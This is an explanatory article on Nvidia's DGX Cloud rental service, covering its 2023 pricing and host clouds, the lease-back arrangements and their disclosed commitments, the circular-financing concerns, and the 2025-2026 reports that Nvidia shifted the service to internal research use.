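# Nvidia DGX Cloud: the rented AI service, the leases behind it and the turn to internal use

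## What DGX Cloud offered businesses in 2023

Nvidia DGX Cloud is a computing service that the American chip maker Nvidia launched on March 21, 2023. Businesses could rent the kind of computers used to train large AI models by the month, along with Nvidia's software and help from its engineers. Many of the machines were in the data centers of other companies, which had bought Nvidia's chips and rented the finished servers back to Nvidia. From September 2025, news outlets reported that Nvidia was shifting the service toward use by its own engineers, although its contractual commitments for rented computing kept growing.

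Most large AI models are trained and run on chips called graphics processing units, or GPUs, and Nvidia sells most of these chips. DGX is Nvidia's own brand of AI server. Each server in the 2023 offer held eight GPUs, and a DGX Cloud "instance" was one rented server. The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda, often called AI clouds, mainly rent out GPUs. Both kinds of company buy GPUs from Nvidia.

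### Why a chip maker would rent out computers

Nvidia already made its money by selling to these companies, so its reason for renting computers to their customers is not obvious. According to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Bends The Clouds To Its Own Financial Will* (2023), Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, argued that many businesses wanted to train AI models but could not spend millions of dollars on their own supercomputer. The Next Platform itself put more weight on software. Nvidia by then had more people working on software than on hardware, and a service under its own name let it charge for their work. The publication judged that Nvidia could not afford to build a rival to AWS or Azure, so Nvidia sold its service on top of theirs.

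The Decoder reported in September 2023 that Nvidia also gave a more modest reason for the service. Nvidia said it knew its own hardware best and could show other companies how to set up GPUs well by running servers inside their data centers. The same article suggested a defensive motive. AWS, Microsoft and Google were designing AI chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia, but a business that trained its models on DGX Cloud could switch clouds and would still need Nvidia's hardware.

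These motives imply different standards of success. The service could stay small and still teach cloud companies good practice, but it needed many paying customers to succeed as a source of software revenue.

### Who paid whom

In 2022, before DGX Cloud launched, Nvidia proposed to AWS and other cloud companies that it lease Nvidia-powered servers in their data centers and rent them to AI developers, according to The Information's *Nvidia Muscles Into Cloud Services, Rankling AWS* (2023). Some of those developers were already among the cloud companies' biggest customers. Nvidia's bargaining position improved during the talks. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, demand for GPU servers exceeded what the cloud companies could supply, and Nvidia was about to release a new chip, the H100, that they all needed. Microsoft, Google and Oracle accepted the proposal, but AWS refused.

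A cloud company bought GPUs from Nvidia, installed them in its data center and kept them running. Nvidia then rented the servers containing those GPUs from the company, an arrangement known as a lease-back. Nvidia put two software products on the rented servers. Base Command is the control panel where customers submit and monitor training jobs. AI Enterprise is a suite of more than 100 programming frameworks and pretrained models, according to Paikeday in *NVIDIA DGX Cloud Now Available to Supercharge Generative AI Training*, Nvidia's announcement of the general release. Manuvir Das, then Nvidia's vice president of enterprise computing, told The Next Platform that the customer only had to submit a job, point to a dataset and press "go", and the software would spread the work across the machines.

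Nvidia sold businesses monthly access to servers it leased from cloud companies, which had earlier bought the chips from Nvidia. The Decoder noted that Nvidia charged more than it paid in rent. The difference had to cover the software and support staff as well as any profit. Nvidia owed rent on a leased server even if no customer used it, so it also carried the risk of low demand.

Nvidia also dealt with the customer. Das said that Nvidia set the prices and collected the money even when a business ordered through a cloud company's online marketplace. Under Nvidia's own service terms for DGX Cloud, its staff administered the account jointly with the customer during a trial, monitored the jobs and tracked the results. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein quoted by The Decoder, thought this was enough to explain AWS's refusal: "it's Nvidia that actually owns the customer relationship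 here." He added that the cloud companies that had agreed were smaller than AWS and could hope to win business from it through DGX Cloud.

Nvidia denied that it was competing with the cloud providers. It meant to manage AI work inside their clouds, in cooperation with them, and the City University of New York's journalism school compared the service to a Starbucks kiosk inside a Barnes & Noble bookstore. The comparison is a little generous, because cloud providers also rented out Nvidia's chips themselves. A business that wanted Nvidia's chips in Oracle's data center, for example, could rent them from either Oracle or Nvidia. According to Data Center Dynamics, two small providers, CoreWeave and Cirrascale, were already renting out H100s in the week of the launch, Oracle had a limited number on offer, Microsoft had a preview, and AWS and Google Cloud planned to follow.

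### What $36,999 a month bought

Nvidia's launch release, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Launches DGX Cloud, Giving Every Enterprise Instant Access to AI Supercomputer* (2023), listed instances starting at $36,999 a month, each with eight H100 or A100 GPUs. Each GPU had 80 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 640 gigabytes per instance. A fast network joined the instances so that a customer could rent several and train one model across all of them, as the largest models require. At the starting price, a cluster of 32 instances, or 256 GPUs, would have cost about $1.2 million a month.

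The release didn't say which of the two chips that price bought. It was the A100, the predecessor of the H100, which was new and in high demand. A launch-day news report carried by Slashdot's *Nvidia DGX Cloud* (2023) gave $36,999 a month as the starting price for "the A100 tier". An undated Nvidia datasheet for the service is consistent with this, listing eight A100s per server and no H100s. According to the datasheet, the rent also covered 10 terabytes of storage per instance, 10 terabytes of outgoing data a month for each customer, round-the-clock support and a named technical account manager.

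Cloud companies usually quote GPU prices by the hour. With about 730 hours in a month, $36,999 a month for eight GPUs comes to about $6.34 per GPU-hour if the machine is never idle. Customers paid for the whole month however much they used it, so one who kept the GPUs busy half the time in effect paid $12.67 per GPU-hour of use.

This was expensive by the standards of the time. In July 2023, AIwire (2023) compared the price with the $19,854 a month, or about $3.40 per GPU-hour, that Azure charged for its own instance with eight A100s. DGX Cloud cost nearly twice as much for the same number and type of chips. Part of the difference paid for the software and the engineers, which a customer of plain Azure would have had to buy separately or do without. Businesses could also buy a DGX server, which cost upwards of $200,000, according to the report that Slashdot carried. At DGX Cloud's starting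 price, a renter would have spent that much in five and a half months. But owners also had to find a building, electricity and people to run the server, and in 2023 they had to wait for delivery. Nvidia's release promoted DGX Cloud as a way to avoid queuing for scarce machines.

An undated Microsoft Azure Marketplace listing, *NVIDIA DGX Cloud*, offers the service from $19,699 per server per month to customers who commit for 12 months. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about $3.37 per GPU-hour, 47% below the launch price and almost exactly what Azure charged for its own A100s in 2023. Some of the reduction is an ordinary discount for a long commitment. Without a date for the listing, it is impossible to tell how much reflects falling GPU prices, which bear on Nvidia's later retreat.

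### The hosts, from Oracle to AWS

Oracle's cloud was the first to host DGX Cloud. Nvidia executives said at the launch that the service was already live there, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Nvidia Launches AI Supercomputer Cloud Service*. The Next Platform also named Equinix, which rents out data center space, among the first hosts. DGX Cloud became generally available on July 25, 2023. Paikeday said it had thousands of GPUs on Oracle's cloud and more machines on Nvidia's own infrastructure in the United States and the United Kingdom.

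DGX Cloud reached Azure later than planned. In March Nvidia (2023) had promised that the service would run there from the next quarter, with Google Cloud to follow soon after. On the day of the general release, SiliconANGLE (2023) still described both as future hosts. By early December, The Information's *Why Amazon and Nvidia Are Teaming Up in the Cloud* (2023) listed Google, Microsoft and Oracle as offering H100s through DGX Cloud, so the service must have opened on Azure and Google Cloud in the roughly four months between.

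AWS, the largest cloud company, refused to take part until November. Dave Brown, an AWS vice president, explained why in a June interview with Reuters, published in Cyprus Mail's *Amazon's cloud unit is considering AMD's new AI chips* (2023). He said AWS had looked at the business model and "it didn't make a lot of sense" for a company with long experience of building reliable servers and expertise in supply chains. AWS preferred to design its servers from the ground up, and it sold access to H100s in those servers instead.

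On November 28, 2023, Nvidia and AWS announced that AWS would host DGX Cloud after all. The terms, set out in Amazon's *AWS to offer first cloud AI supercomputer with NVIDIA Grace Hopper Superchip* (2023), partly met Brown's objection. AWS would be the first host to run the service on the GH200, a module that combines a general-purpose processor with a Hopper GPU, the same generation as the H100. Thirty-two modules would form a single instance with up to 20 terabytes of shared memory. AWS would connect the systems through its own network technology and manage them with its own security and virtualization hardware. Brown told reporters that this was "not the normal DGX" but a version that the two companies would develop together, according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia, AWS re:Invent partnership with generative AI in mind*. The announcement did not include the rent, contract length or opening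 date.

It included a second project, Project Ceiba, which in hindsight may be the more significant part. AWS would host a supercomputer of 16,384 GH200 modules for Nvidia's own researchers to use for work on language models, graphics, robotics, self-driving cars and climate prediction. Amazon's release described Ceiba as the newest DGX Cloud supercomputer, so eight months after the launch the brand already covered machines that Nvidia rented for itself. Ceiba would have as many GPUs as 2,048 of the instances on sale to businesses.

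Hosting DGX Cloud is separate from listing it in a cloud company's marketplace, an online shop where customers can order other firms' products and have them added to their cloud bill. Oracle had hosted the service since March 2023 but announced its marketplace listing only on October 19 (Oracle, 2023). An undated Nvidia page describes the AWS marketplace listing as a "private offer," in which a business contacts Nvidia's sales staff, who decide whether it qualifies and quote a price. The November 2023 agreement with AWS covered where the machines would be housed, so the listing can't be dated from it.

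In March 2024, Oracle announced that DGX Cloud on its infrastructure would grow to more than 20,000 GB200s, chips from the generation after Hopper (Oracle, 2024).

### The first customers

Nvidia named three users in its launch release. Amgen, a biotechnology company, trained language models on protein sequences to speed up its search for drugs, using BioNeMo, Nvidia's drug discovery software. Peter Grandsard, a research director there, said the service made training three times faster and the analysis afterwards up to 100 times faster than on "alternative platforms". He did not name those platforms, and he linked the larger speedup to RAPIDS, an Nvidia software library, so it is little evidence of how fast the rented hardware was. CCC Intelligent Solutions, which makes software for insurers, used DGX Cloud to develop models that help settle car insurance claims. ServiceNow, a business software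 company, used it alongside its own DGX servers for research on language models, code generation and causal analysis.

The Next Platform added the telephone company AT&T and the picture agencies Getty Images and Shutterstock to the list, and The Decoder added Adobe. The agencies and Adobe were training models that generate images and other media. Apart from the picture agencies, the customers were mostly large companies with technical staff, and at least ServiceNow already owned the hardware, so they did not quite match the businesses in Huang's argument, for which a supercomputer was out of reach.

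The number of other customers is hard to establish. The launch release gave no customer count or sales target. Paikeday's July post listed the industries that users came from (health care, finance, insurance and software), but the only number it gave was for supply, the thousands of GPUs online. In August 2023 Huang told analysts that DGX Cloud had been "an enormous success", but The Decoder's report of the remark included no revenue figure to support it.

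## Nvidia's commitments to rent back computing

Nvidia's quarterly accounts do not list DGX Cloud's revenue separately. They do give the total rent that Nvidia has agreed to pay cloud companies in future years, which it calls its multiyear cloud service agreement commitments. This total excludes rent already paid, so it falls every quarter unless Nvidia signs new contracts.

Nvidia's commitments to rent back computing came to $2.43 billion on April 30, 2023, less than six weeks after DGX Cloud launched. They had grown to $11.3 billion by October 27, 2024, and $26 billion by October 26, 2025, according to Nvidia's quarterly reports (*Form 10-Q*, 2024; *Form 10-Q*, 2025). Nvidia (2026) reported $30 billion for April 26, 2026, and the graphics industry analyst Jon Peddie gave $29 billion for July 26, 2026, in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*.

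| Date | Cloud service agreement commitments | Nvidia's revenue in the quarter ending that day | Commitments as a share of that revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 30, 2023 | $2.43 billion | $7.2 billion | 34% |
| October 27, 2024 | $11.3 billion | $35.1 billion | 32% |
| July 27, 2025 | no separate figure | $46.7 billion | unknown |
| October 26, 2025 | $26 billion | $57.0 billion | 46% |
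| April 26, 2026 | $30 billion | $81.6 billion | 37% |
| July 26, 2026 | $29 billion | $96.2 billion | 30% |

The percentages compare several years of future rent with three months of revenue, so they are useful only for comparing dates. Between April 2023 and July 2026, the commitments grew almost twelvefold and quarterly revenue grew more than thirteenfold. The commitments were therefore slightly smaller relative to revenue at the end of the period than at the start, though October 2025 was an exception.

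### The jump in the autumn of 2025

News reports in September 2025 put the commitments at about $13 billion. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter ended July 27, 2025, its most recent accounts at the time, combined cloud agreements with chip components, software licenses and other purchases into a total of $45.8 billion. The filing can't confirm the $13 billion, but readers can use it to judge whether that figure is plausible.

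Nvidia reported that about $30.9 billion of the $45.8 billion was due by the end of fiscal 2026, which closed on January 25, 2026, and the other $14.8 billion was due later. Components are mostly near-term purchases, while cloud agreements run for years, so most of the cloud rent should be in the later group. That is consistent with a cloud total of $13 billion. The total could be far above $15 billion only if Nvidia owed an unusually large amount of rent in the last six months of fiscal 2026.

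The commitments were already growing by then. The combined total had been $43.5 billion three months earlier, and Nvidia attributed the increase to additional cloud agreements for research, according to the *Form 8-K* (2025) that accompanied its August 27 results.

The same breakdown implies that Nvidia added at least about $10 billion of cloud rent between July 27 and October 26. In July, its purchase commitments of every kind for the period after January 2026 totaled $14.8 billion. In October, its cloud agreements alone required $25 billion in payments after that date. If the press figure was right, the cloud commitments doubled in three months. During those months, in September 2025, news outlets reported that Nvidia was turning DGX Cloud away from outside customers.

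### When the rent is due

Nvidia has published both the total and the payment schedule. Its fiscal years run about one year ahead of the calendar, so fiscal 2027 covers roughly 2026.

| Fiscal year | Schedule on October 26, 2025 | Schedule on April 26, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 (fourth quarter) | $1 billion | already past |
| 2027 | $6 billion | $6 billion (last three quarters only) |
| 2028 | $6 billion | $7 billion |
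| 2029 | $5 billion | $7 billion |
| 2030 | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| 2031 | $4 billion (2031 and later) | $3 billion |
| 2032 and later | included in the line above | $2 billion |
| Total | $26 billion | $30 billion |

In October 2025 Nvidia expected to pay about $1.5 billion a quarter in rent during fiscal 2027. By April 2026 it expected to pay about $2 billion a quarter for the rest of that year. Its total commitments rose by $4 billion over those six months, even though it paid two quarters of rent, perhaps $2.5 billion on the earlier schedule, so it had probably signed roughly $6 billion or $7 billion of new agreements.

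Nvidia was probably still signing new contracts, though more slowly, when its rental commitments slipped from $30 billion to $29 billion between April and July 2026. About $2 billion of rent was due in the quarter, so the total would have dropped to $28 billion if Nvidia had signed nothing. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded to the nearest billion, but they give no sign that Nvidia was canceling contracts.

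### How the commitments can shrink

The October 2025 total is also less firm than a debt of the same size. Nvidia told investors that some of the capacity might be "reduced, terminated or sold to others by the CSPs" (cloud service providers), which would lower its commitments. For example, if Nvidia agreed to rent 1,000 servers for four years and the cloud company found another customer for 400 of them after one year, Nvidia would owe no rent on those 400 for the remaining three years, provided the contract allowed the resale.

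The wording applies to "some" capacity, and Nvidia did not say how much. It is also unclear whether Nvidia can cut the capacity itself or must wait for the cloud company to do so. For the contracts that allow resale, the $26 billion includes rent that Nvidia may never have to pay.

Resale also makes Nvidia's payments depend on demand for its chips. Nvidia's commitment shrinks when the cloud company finds another tenant, which is easy when GPUs are scarce. There may be no other tenant when demand is weak, so Nvidia is most likely to keep paying when the cloud company most needs the rent.

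By April 2026 Nvidia had shortened the clause, stating only that capacity might be reduced or terminated. It no longer mentioned resale or stated explicitly that its commitments would fall as a result. The contracts may have changed, or Nvidia may have changed only the wording.

### A reported lease of 18,000 GPUs

Nvidia's filings list total commitments but not individual contracts. News reports in September 2025 described a four-year contract to rent 18,000 GPUs from the AI cloud company Lambda for about $1.5 billion. That is slightly more GPUs than Nvidia and AWS planned for Project Ceiba. The reported rent equals about 6% of Nvidia's October 2025 commitments of $26 billion.

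The total rent and the number of GPUs show the size of the deal but little about the price per GPU. Dividing the rent by the number of GPUs and the hours in four years would give a rate comparable with what DGX Cloud charged its customers only if all 18,000 GPUs were of the same type and Nvidia had rented all of them for the full four years. An older chip costs much less to rent than a new one, and a one-year lease costs less in total than a four-year lease. Nvidia's commitments note does not name the cloud companies it rents from, so we can't use it to confirm the lease terms or who owns the GPUs.

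### Leases of buildings, guarantees and unsold capacity

Nvidia has other large obligations that involve data centers, and it is easy to add them to the cloud commitments by mistake.

A cloud service agreement lets Nvidia use working computers that another company owns and runs, while a data center lease provides only the building. In April 2026 Nvidia had signed $32.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, primarily for data centers to support its research, with terms of 3 to 20 years. The total was $4.2 billion in October 2024 and $7.1 billion in July 2025, though the October 2024 figure included offices as a main item. These leases have grown much faster than the cloud commitments, and by April 2026 they were slightly larger. Nvidia may not occupy all the buildings it leases, because in August 2026 it expected to reassign some newly signed leases to other companies, according to Peddie.

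A guarantee costs Nvidia money only if a partner fails to pay its own landlord. The first guarantee in Nvidia's accounts, from the autumn of 2025, covered up to $860 million of one partner's lease. In return, Nvidia received warrants, or rights to buy shares in the partner. By April 2026, guarantees covered up to $3.5 billion across several partners. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion more for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI is to lease. The first part of that guarantee is expected to take effect in fiscal 2029.

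Nvidia can also promise to buy computing capacity that a partner fails to sell. The cost depends on how much capacity other customers leave idle. Under a cloud service agreement, by contrast, Nvidia gets machines for its own use from the start.

### How a lease-back passes through the accounts

A lease-back begins with an ordinary sale of chips, which Nvidia records as revenue. Many cloud companies buy through a server maker or another intermediary, which is then Nvidia's direct customer.

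When Nvidia agrees to rent the machines, it adds the future rent to the commitments it discloses in the notes to its accounts. The rent becomes an expense as Nvidia receives the computing. Nvidia's balance sheet for October 26, 2025 showed total liabilities of $42.3 billion. Its line for commitments gave no amount and only referred readers to the note.

The type of expense depends on who uses the server. If Nvidia's engineers use it, the rent is a research and development cost. If Nvidia rents the server to a business, as in the original DGX Cloud offer, the rent is a cost of providing a service, and Nvidia counts such costs in its cost of revenue. Moving a server from customers to engineers therefore moves its rent from cost of revenue to research and development, where it no longer counts against gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sells.

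A hypothetical example shows the effect on profit. Suppose an AI cloud buys $100 million of chips from Nvidia and rents them back to it for $30 million a year over four years. At Nvidia's gross margin in the October 2025 quarter, about 73%, the company would make $73 million on the sale. After rent, it would be $43 million ahead in the first year. In each of the next three years it would pay another $30 million, with no further income from the sale. Over the four years, Nvidia would pay $47 million more in rent than it made on the sale, and would get four years of computing in exchange.

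If Nvidia had kept the chips and run them itself, it would have recorded no sale and paid about $27 million to make them, plus the cost of housing, powering and maintaining the servers. The lease-back therefore adds to reported revenue and brings profit forward, but the later rent offsets that profit.

Under American accounting rules, a company that pays its own customer must normally subtract the payment from its revenue, unless it receives a distinct good or service in return. Even then, it must subtract any part of the payment above the fair value of what it received. Nvidia therefore doesn't have to subtract rent paid at a market price for computing it needs, but rent for computing it doesn't need, or at an inflated price, would be a disguised discount on the chips. Outsiders can't check from the accounts whether the rent includes such a discount, because Nvidia does not match the rent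 it pays each cloud company with the chips that company bought.

### Whether Nvidia props up demand for its own chips

The worry that a supplier is paying its customers to buy from it is usually called "circular financing". In August 2026, Peddie argued that two of Nvidia's other deals raised "real circular-financing concerns" because Nvidia was funding the companies that buy its chips. The deals were the guarantee for the Ohio campus and a partnership with six Wall Street firms that aims to finance $500 billion of AI infrastructure.

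Lease-backs can help young AI cloud companies borrow the money to buy GPUs. Nvidia has told investors that companies with less capital may struggle to finance large projects, and that this could reduce the scale of AI adoption. Lenders want to know who will rent the machines. If Nvidia signs a contract to rent them for several years, the company has an assured income and can borrow more to buy more chips. Nvidia reports the chip sale as revenue, and investors see rising demand, though part of it depends on Nvidia's own spending.

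Nvidia says it needs the computers itself. Peddie quoted Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, as saying in August 2026 that the cloud agreements and data center leases supply the infrastructure "powering our R&D". Her examples included designing and testing chips, networking products and whole systems, as well as Nvidia's own AI models, such as Nemotron, and its software for self-driving vehicles.

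Nvidia's research accounts are consistent with this. In the July 2025 quarter, it spent 39% more on research and development than a year earlier. Within that budget, spending on computing and infrastructure rose 68%, while pay and benefits rose 30%. In October 2025 Nvidia expected to pay $6 billion in rent during fiscal 2027, nearly a third of its annual research spending at the rate of $4.7 billion a quarter it was then running. A company that trains its own models could plausibly spend that much on computing, but these figures only show how Nvidia classifies the cost, not how heavily the rented machines are used.

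The size of the commitments is better evidence against the strongest version of the objection. The $29 billion outstanding in July 2026 was less than Nvidia's average monthly revenue in that quarter. The rent due in the quarter was about $2 billion, or about 2% of revenue. Even if cloud companies spent all of it on more Nvidia chips, the effect on total demand would be small. Nvidia then reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ended October 25, 2026, almost $20 billion more than in the previous quarter. Rent on this scale could not have produced that increase.

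The need for computing doesn't fully answer the objection, though, because Nvidia could meet at least part of that need with its own servers. Renting has practical advantages, since a cloud company may already have a finished building with enough electricity, which Nvidia would have to wait years to build. But the same contract can also turn machines for Nvidia's own use into sales to another company.

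The objection is strongest for individual AI clouds. A $1.5 billion contract makes little difference to Nvidia, but it could provide much of a small company's income and support the loans it used to buy its chips. If Nvidia did not renew, the company would have to find other customers for machines that were by then four years old.

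## The turn to internal use, 2025 to 2026

The first report that Nvidia was turning DGX Cloud over to its own engineers came from a news outlet with one unnamed source. Nvidia did not announce the change, and it denied the report. The evidence became stronger over the following year, though parts of it are still weaker than the headlines suggested.

### The report of September 12, 2025

The Information first reported, in *Nvidia Steps Back From Cloud Effort to Compete with AWS*, that Nvidia had reduced its efforts to attract businesses to DGX Cloud and planned to use the service mainly for its own researchers, whose work ranges from designing chips to developing AI models. Both claims came from one person with direct knowledge of the situation.

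Someone in that position could know whether Nvidia still wanted its sales staff to look for customers. The claim about future use is less certain, because a company can change its plans. The claims were also modest, since Nvidia could sell the service less actively and use most of it internally while still serving its existing customers.

Other outlets repeated The Information's story within a day but did not confirm it independently. Investing.com's *Nvidia scales back DGX Cloud business, shifts focus to internal use* (2025) noted that nobody had reported the shift before. Philbert Shih, an analyst at Structure Research, wrote on September 16 in *NVIDIA said to be focused less on DGX Cloud* (2025) that it was not entirely clear what the change meant. Shih guessed that Nvidia would keep DGX Cloud for select customers and for its own training and testing.

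### Nvidia's denial

Alexis Black Bjorlin, who ran DGX Cloud, rejected the report. According to Zhitong's *NVIDIA is reported to internalize DGX Cloud* (2025), Bjorlin said that Nvidia's strategy toward outside customers had not changed and that both its researchers and its customers needed a great deal of computing. Bjorlin also said that the service was fully booked and would keep expanding, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia rumored to focus DGX Cloud on own research*.

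Bjorlin knew more about the service than any outsider, but also had good reason to reassure customers. The denial conflicts with the report less than it seems to, because "fully booked" could include Nvidia's own bookings. If DGX Cloud had 20,000 GPUs, of which Nvidia's researchers reserved 18,000 and outside businesses 2,000, the service would be fully booked and still have paying customers. But nine-tenths of the GPUs would be in internal use, and the sales staff would have nothing left to sell. These numbers are invented, but a similar split would make most of both accounts true. The accounts mainly disagree about whether Nvidia had decided to put less effort into finding customers.

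Internal use of DGX Cloud was not new in 2025. Nvidia had put the name on Project Ceiba, a supercomputer for its own researchers, in November 2023. But in 2025 it was unclear how much of the service was left for outside customers.

Investors seem not to have cared much about the report. Nvidia's shares were up 0.5% that Friday morning, according to GuruFocus' *Nvidia Pushes Back On DGX Cloud Strategy Concerns*.

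### The reorganization of December 2025

The second report, The Information's *Nvidia Restructures Cloud Team After Retreating From AWS Competition*, had better sources, citing several people and an internal memo. Nvidia had reorganized its cloud team the week before, reassigning the head of the division and several related executives, while others left the company. The story was out by December 23, when The Information's *Nvidia’s Retreat of AWS-like Cloud Ambitions, SpaceX IPO and 2026 IPO Outlook* (2025) featured Wayne Ma, one of the story's two reporters.

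A reorganization is easier to confirm than a change in sales effort because it either happened or did not, and Nvidia had described this one to its staff in writing.

Three months after denying any change of strategy, Bjorlin no longer ran DGX Cloud. Nvidia had reassigned Bjorlin, who had joined from Meta in 2023, according to Telecomlive's *Nvidia may have just admitted that it cannot take Amazon*. The DGX Cloud team moved into the engineering organization under Dwight Diercks, the senior vice president of software engineering.

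Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly backs away from its effort* said the team's new work was developing AI models, validating software, and testing new GPUs both "pre-silicon" and "post-silicon". Pre-silicon testing checks a chip's design in simulation before a factory makes it, and post-silicon testing checks the finished chip. Nvidia needs this work even if it has no cloud customers. The article wrongly stated that Nvidia's retreat "was announced" in September, when Nvidia had in fact denied it.

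Nvidia's public statements about DGX Cloud also changed between the two reports. Bjorlin's reply in September had mentioned the needs of both customers and researchers. In December a spokesperson said that Nvidia would keep investing in DGX Cloud for advanced research and for the software that its cloud partners need, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia is reportedly reshuffling its cloud efforts to better combat growing competition*. The spokesperson added that Nvidia had always intended the service as a pilot project, from which it would learn to build better systems for those partners. The statement, as TechRadar quoted it, did not mention the businesses that had rented the service.

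The "pilot" description has some support, because Nvidia talked in 2023 about showing cloud companies how to set up GPUs well. But the company was also renting servers to businesses at a premium, and Huang was telling analysts that the service was an enormous success.

### How Nvidia described the service to investors

Press reports in September 2025 said that Nvidia's accounts for the quarter ended July 27 no longer linked its cloud commitments to DGX Cloud. The reports treated the change in wording as further evidence of the retreat.

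The July filing only partly supports this. In the note on commitments, Nvidia listed its multiyear cloud agreements without connecting them to DGX Cloud, but it also didn't explain what most of the other items in the long list were for. Its August results statement is more suggestive, because there Nvidia attributed the latest increase in commitments to cloud agreements for research. However, Nvidia still listed "DGX Cloud computing services" elsewhere in the July filing as one of the businesses in Compute & Networking, the larger of its two reporting segments.

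In November, two months after The Information's first report, Nvidia published its next filing, which makes the July wording look less important. The cloud agreements now had their own paragraph, and Nvidia said it expected to use them for research and "DGX Cloud offerings". "Offerings" normally means things for sale, and Nvidia listed them separately from research. It also kept DGX Cloud in the description of the segment.

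At the end of October 2025, Nvidia was still telling investors that part of its $26 billion of rented computing would support DGX Cloud as something distinct from research. It didn't say how large that part was, so the statement would have been true even if nearly all of the money was for research. Lawyers also often carry such wording over from one filing to the next.

Nvidia dropped DGX Cloud from the segment description in its filing for April 26, 2026. It also shortened the description of its other segment, Graphics, in the same filing, so the omission may be just editing rather than a sign that the business had formally ended.

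### An "internal cloud environment"

Nvidia's website is more conclusive than its filings. In September 2025, according to Zhitong, Nvidia presented DGX Cloud there as a platform for every kind of AI work, from training language models to running them for users, with managed services and expert guidance. On an undated Japanese product page, Nvidia made a similar pitch and invited businesses to discuss their use of generative AI with its experts.

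On its 2026 product page, Nvidia instead calls DGX Cloud its "internal cloud environment for building and operating AI at scale". This is the strongest evidence of the turn, because it is a public statement by Nvidia and doesn't depend on an unnamed source. A company still trying to rent out the service would be unlikely to describe it that way. On the Japanese page, Nvidia recommended the service for mission-critical research and next-generation models without specifying whose. On the 2026 page, it uses almost the same words for its own research and models.

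Nvidia says it uses the service to develop AI models, including Nemotron, a family of open models, to test new system designs, and to run AI applications already in regular use. It refers to training runs across tens of thousands of GPUs, whereas in July 2023 it said the GPUs on Oracle's cloud numbered in the thousands.

DGX Cloud still runs in other companies' data centers, including those of the large cloud providers and Nvidia Cloud Partners, a group of companies that operate clouds based on Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia is therefore renting from the same companies as in 2023, and the main change is who uses the machines. That explains how the sales effort could shrink while the rental commitments grew.

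Nvidia's researchers appear to have plenty of use for the capacity. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at the company, told Fortune (2026) in April that his teams' main complaint was that they wanted more GPUs, and that getting them had become one of his main jobs. "We're all supply constrained," he said. His remarks are evidence of general internal demand, since he was not talking specifically about DGX Cloud.

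### From DGX Cloud to DSX OS

Other companies still benefit from DGX Cloud, but now through software. According to Nvidia's product page, its engineers solve the problems that arise when they run AI on a very large scale, then turn the solutions into software and reference designs that other companies can use. Nvidia distributes the results through DSX OS, a collection of open-source programs for building and operating "AI factories", its name for data centers devoted to AI.

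For example, if one faulty server kept interrupting a training run across thousands of servers, Nvidia's engineers might write a program that spots the fault early, removes the server and restarts the run from its last saved point. Once the program worked reliably inside DGX Cloud, Nvidia could add it to DSX OS, and an AI cloud could install it in its own data center. Because DSX OS is modular, the AI cloud could install only that program.

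This is close to the modest purpose that Nvidia described in 2023, which was to teach cloud companies good practice. The product page is now aimed at cloud companies instead of businesses that want to rent a server. On it, Nvidia invites them to become an "Exemplar Cloud", a status that depends on how their systems perform in benchmark tests relative to cost.

Nvidia now relies on its partners to serve businesses that want a rented AI service. In *NVIDIA Unlocks AI Compute at Scale*, Nvidia describes working with AI clouds to build large AI factories that many customers share, under a model that combines revenue sharing with credit support. Nvidia's rationale is that young AI companies struggle to finance computing, even when they can sign long-term commitments. The AI clouds serve the customers, and Nvidia can still earn a share of the revenue.

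### Whether outside customers are still served

It is unclear whether any business still rents DGX Cloud from Nvidia. The service terms for customers were still online in July 2026. They cover paid subscriptions, charged per server, and standalone trials that Nvidia can end at any time. Nvidia last changed the terms on September 10, 2025, two days before The Information's first report.

One clause in the update lets a customer who wants to leave ask Nvidia for help moving its data to another cloud, with up to two months' notice and normally 30 days for the move. Nvidia more likely included it to comply with European law than to prepare to pull back from selling the service. The European Union's Data Act, which gives cloud customers the right to switch providers, began to apply on September 12, 2025, and sets the same two limits. Nvidia would have needed such a clause only if it had, or still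 hoped for, customers in Europe, so the update is slight evidence that the service was still open to outsiders that month.

Nvidia's accounts for October 2025 also suggest this. They show $2.4 billion of deferred revenue, which is money received but not yet earned, some of it for cloud services. Nvidia did not give a separate figure for cloud services, and it has others besides DGX Cloud, such as the game-streaming service GeForce NOW.

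Outside use probably continued into 2026. Some customers could commit for 12 months, so anyone who did so in the summer of 2025 would have had a contract until the summer of 2026. Under the terms, a customer who leaves early still owes the fees for the full subscription. Nvidia is much less likely to have still been seeking new subscribers by then, given how it describes the service. The terms of use remaining online is little evidence that it was, because leaving them up costs nothing and Nvidia would need them for as long as any old contract was running.

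### DGX Cloud Lepton

In 2025 Nvidia also launched DGX Cloud Lepton, a marketplace where cloud companies offer their own GPUs to outside developers. Nvidia supplies the software that connects the two.

According to Nvidia's documentation, a developer first sets up a workspace and can then use the GPUs for dev pods, batch jobs or endpoints. A dev pod is a temporary computer for writing and trying out code. A batch job, such as a training run, works through a task without supervision and then stops. An endpoint keeps a finished model running so that an app or website can send requests to it. Developers can also connect machines they already own and manage them with the same software, an option called "Bring Your Own Compute".

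The main difference between Lepton and the 2023 offer is that Nvidia no longer bears the risk of low demand. The cloud companies or the developers themselves own the GPUs, so Nvidia does not have to rent them first, and the owners bear the loss when machines sit idle. The cloud companies also have less reason to see Nvidia as a rival, since Lepton can bring them customers. They may still dislike having Nvidia's software between them and the developer, which was part of the objection to DGX Cloud in 2023.

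Nvidia was still promoting Lepton just before the first report of the retreat, publishing a how-to guide on its developer site on September 8, 2025. Lepton's status in 2026 is uncertain. Its documentation is undated, and Nvidia does not mention the marketplace in its 2026 description of DGX Cloud, which names only DSX OS as a way for other companies to get the service's software.

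## Why Nvidia pulled back: the competing explanations

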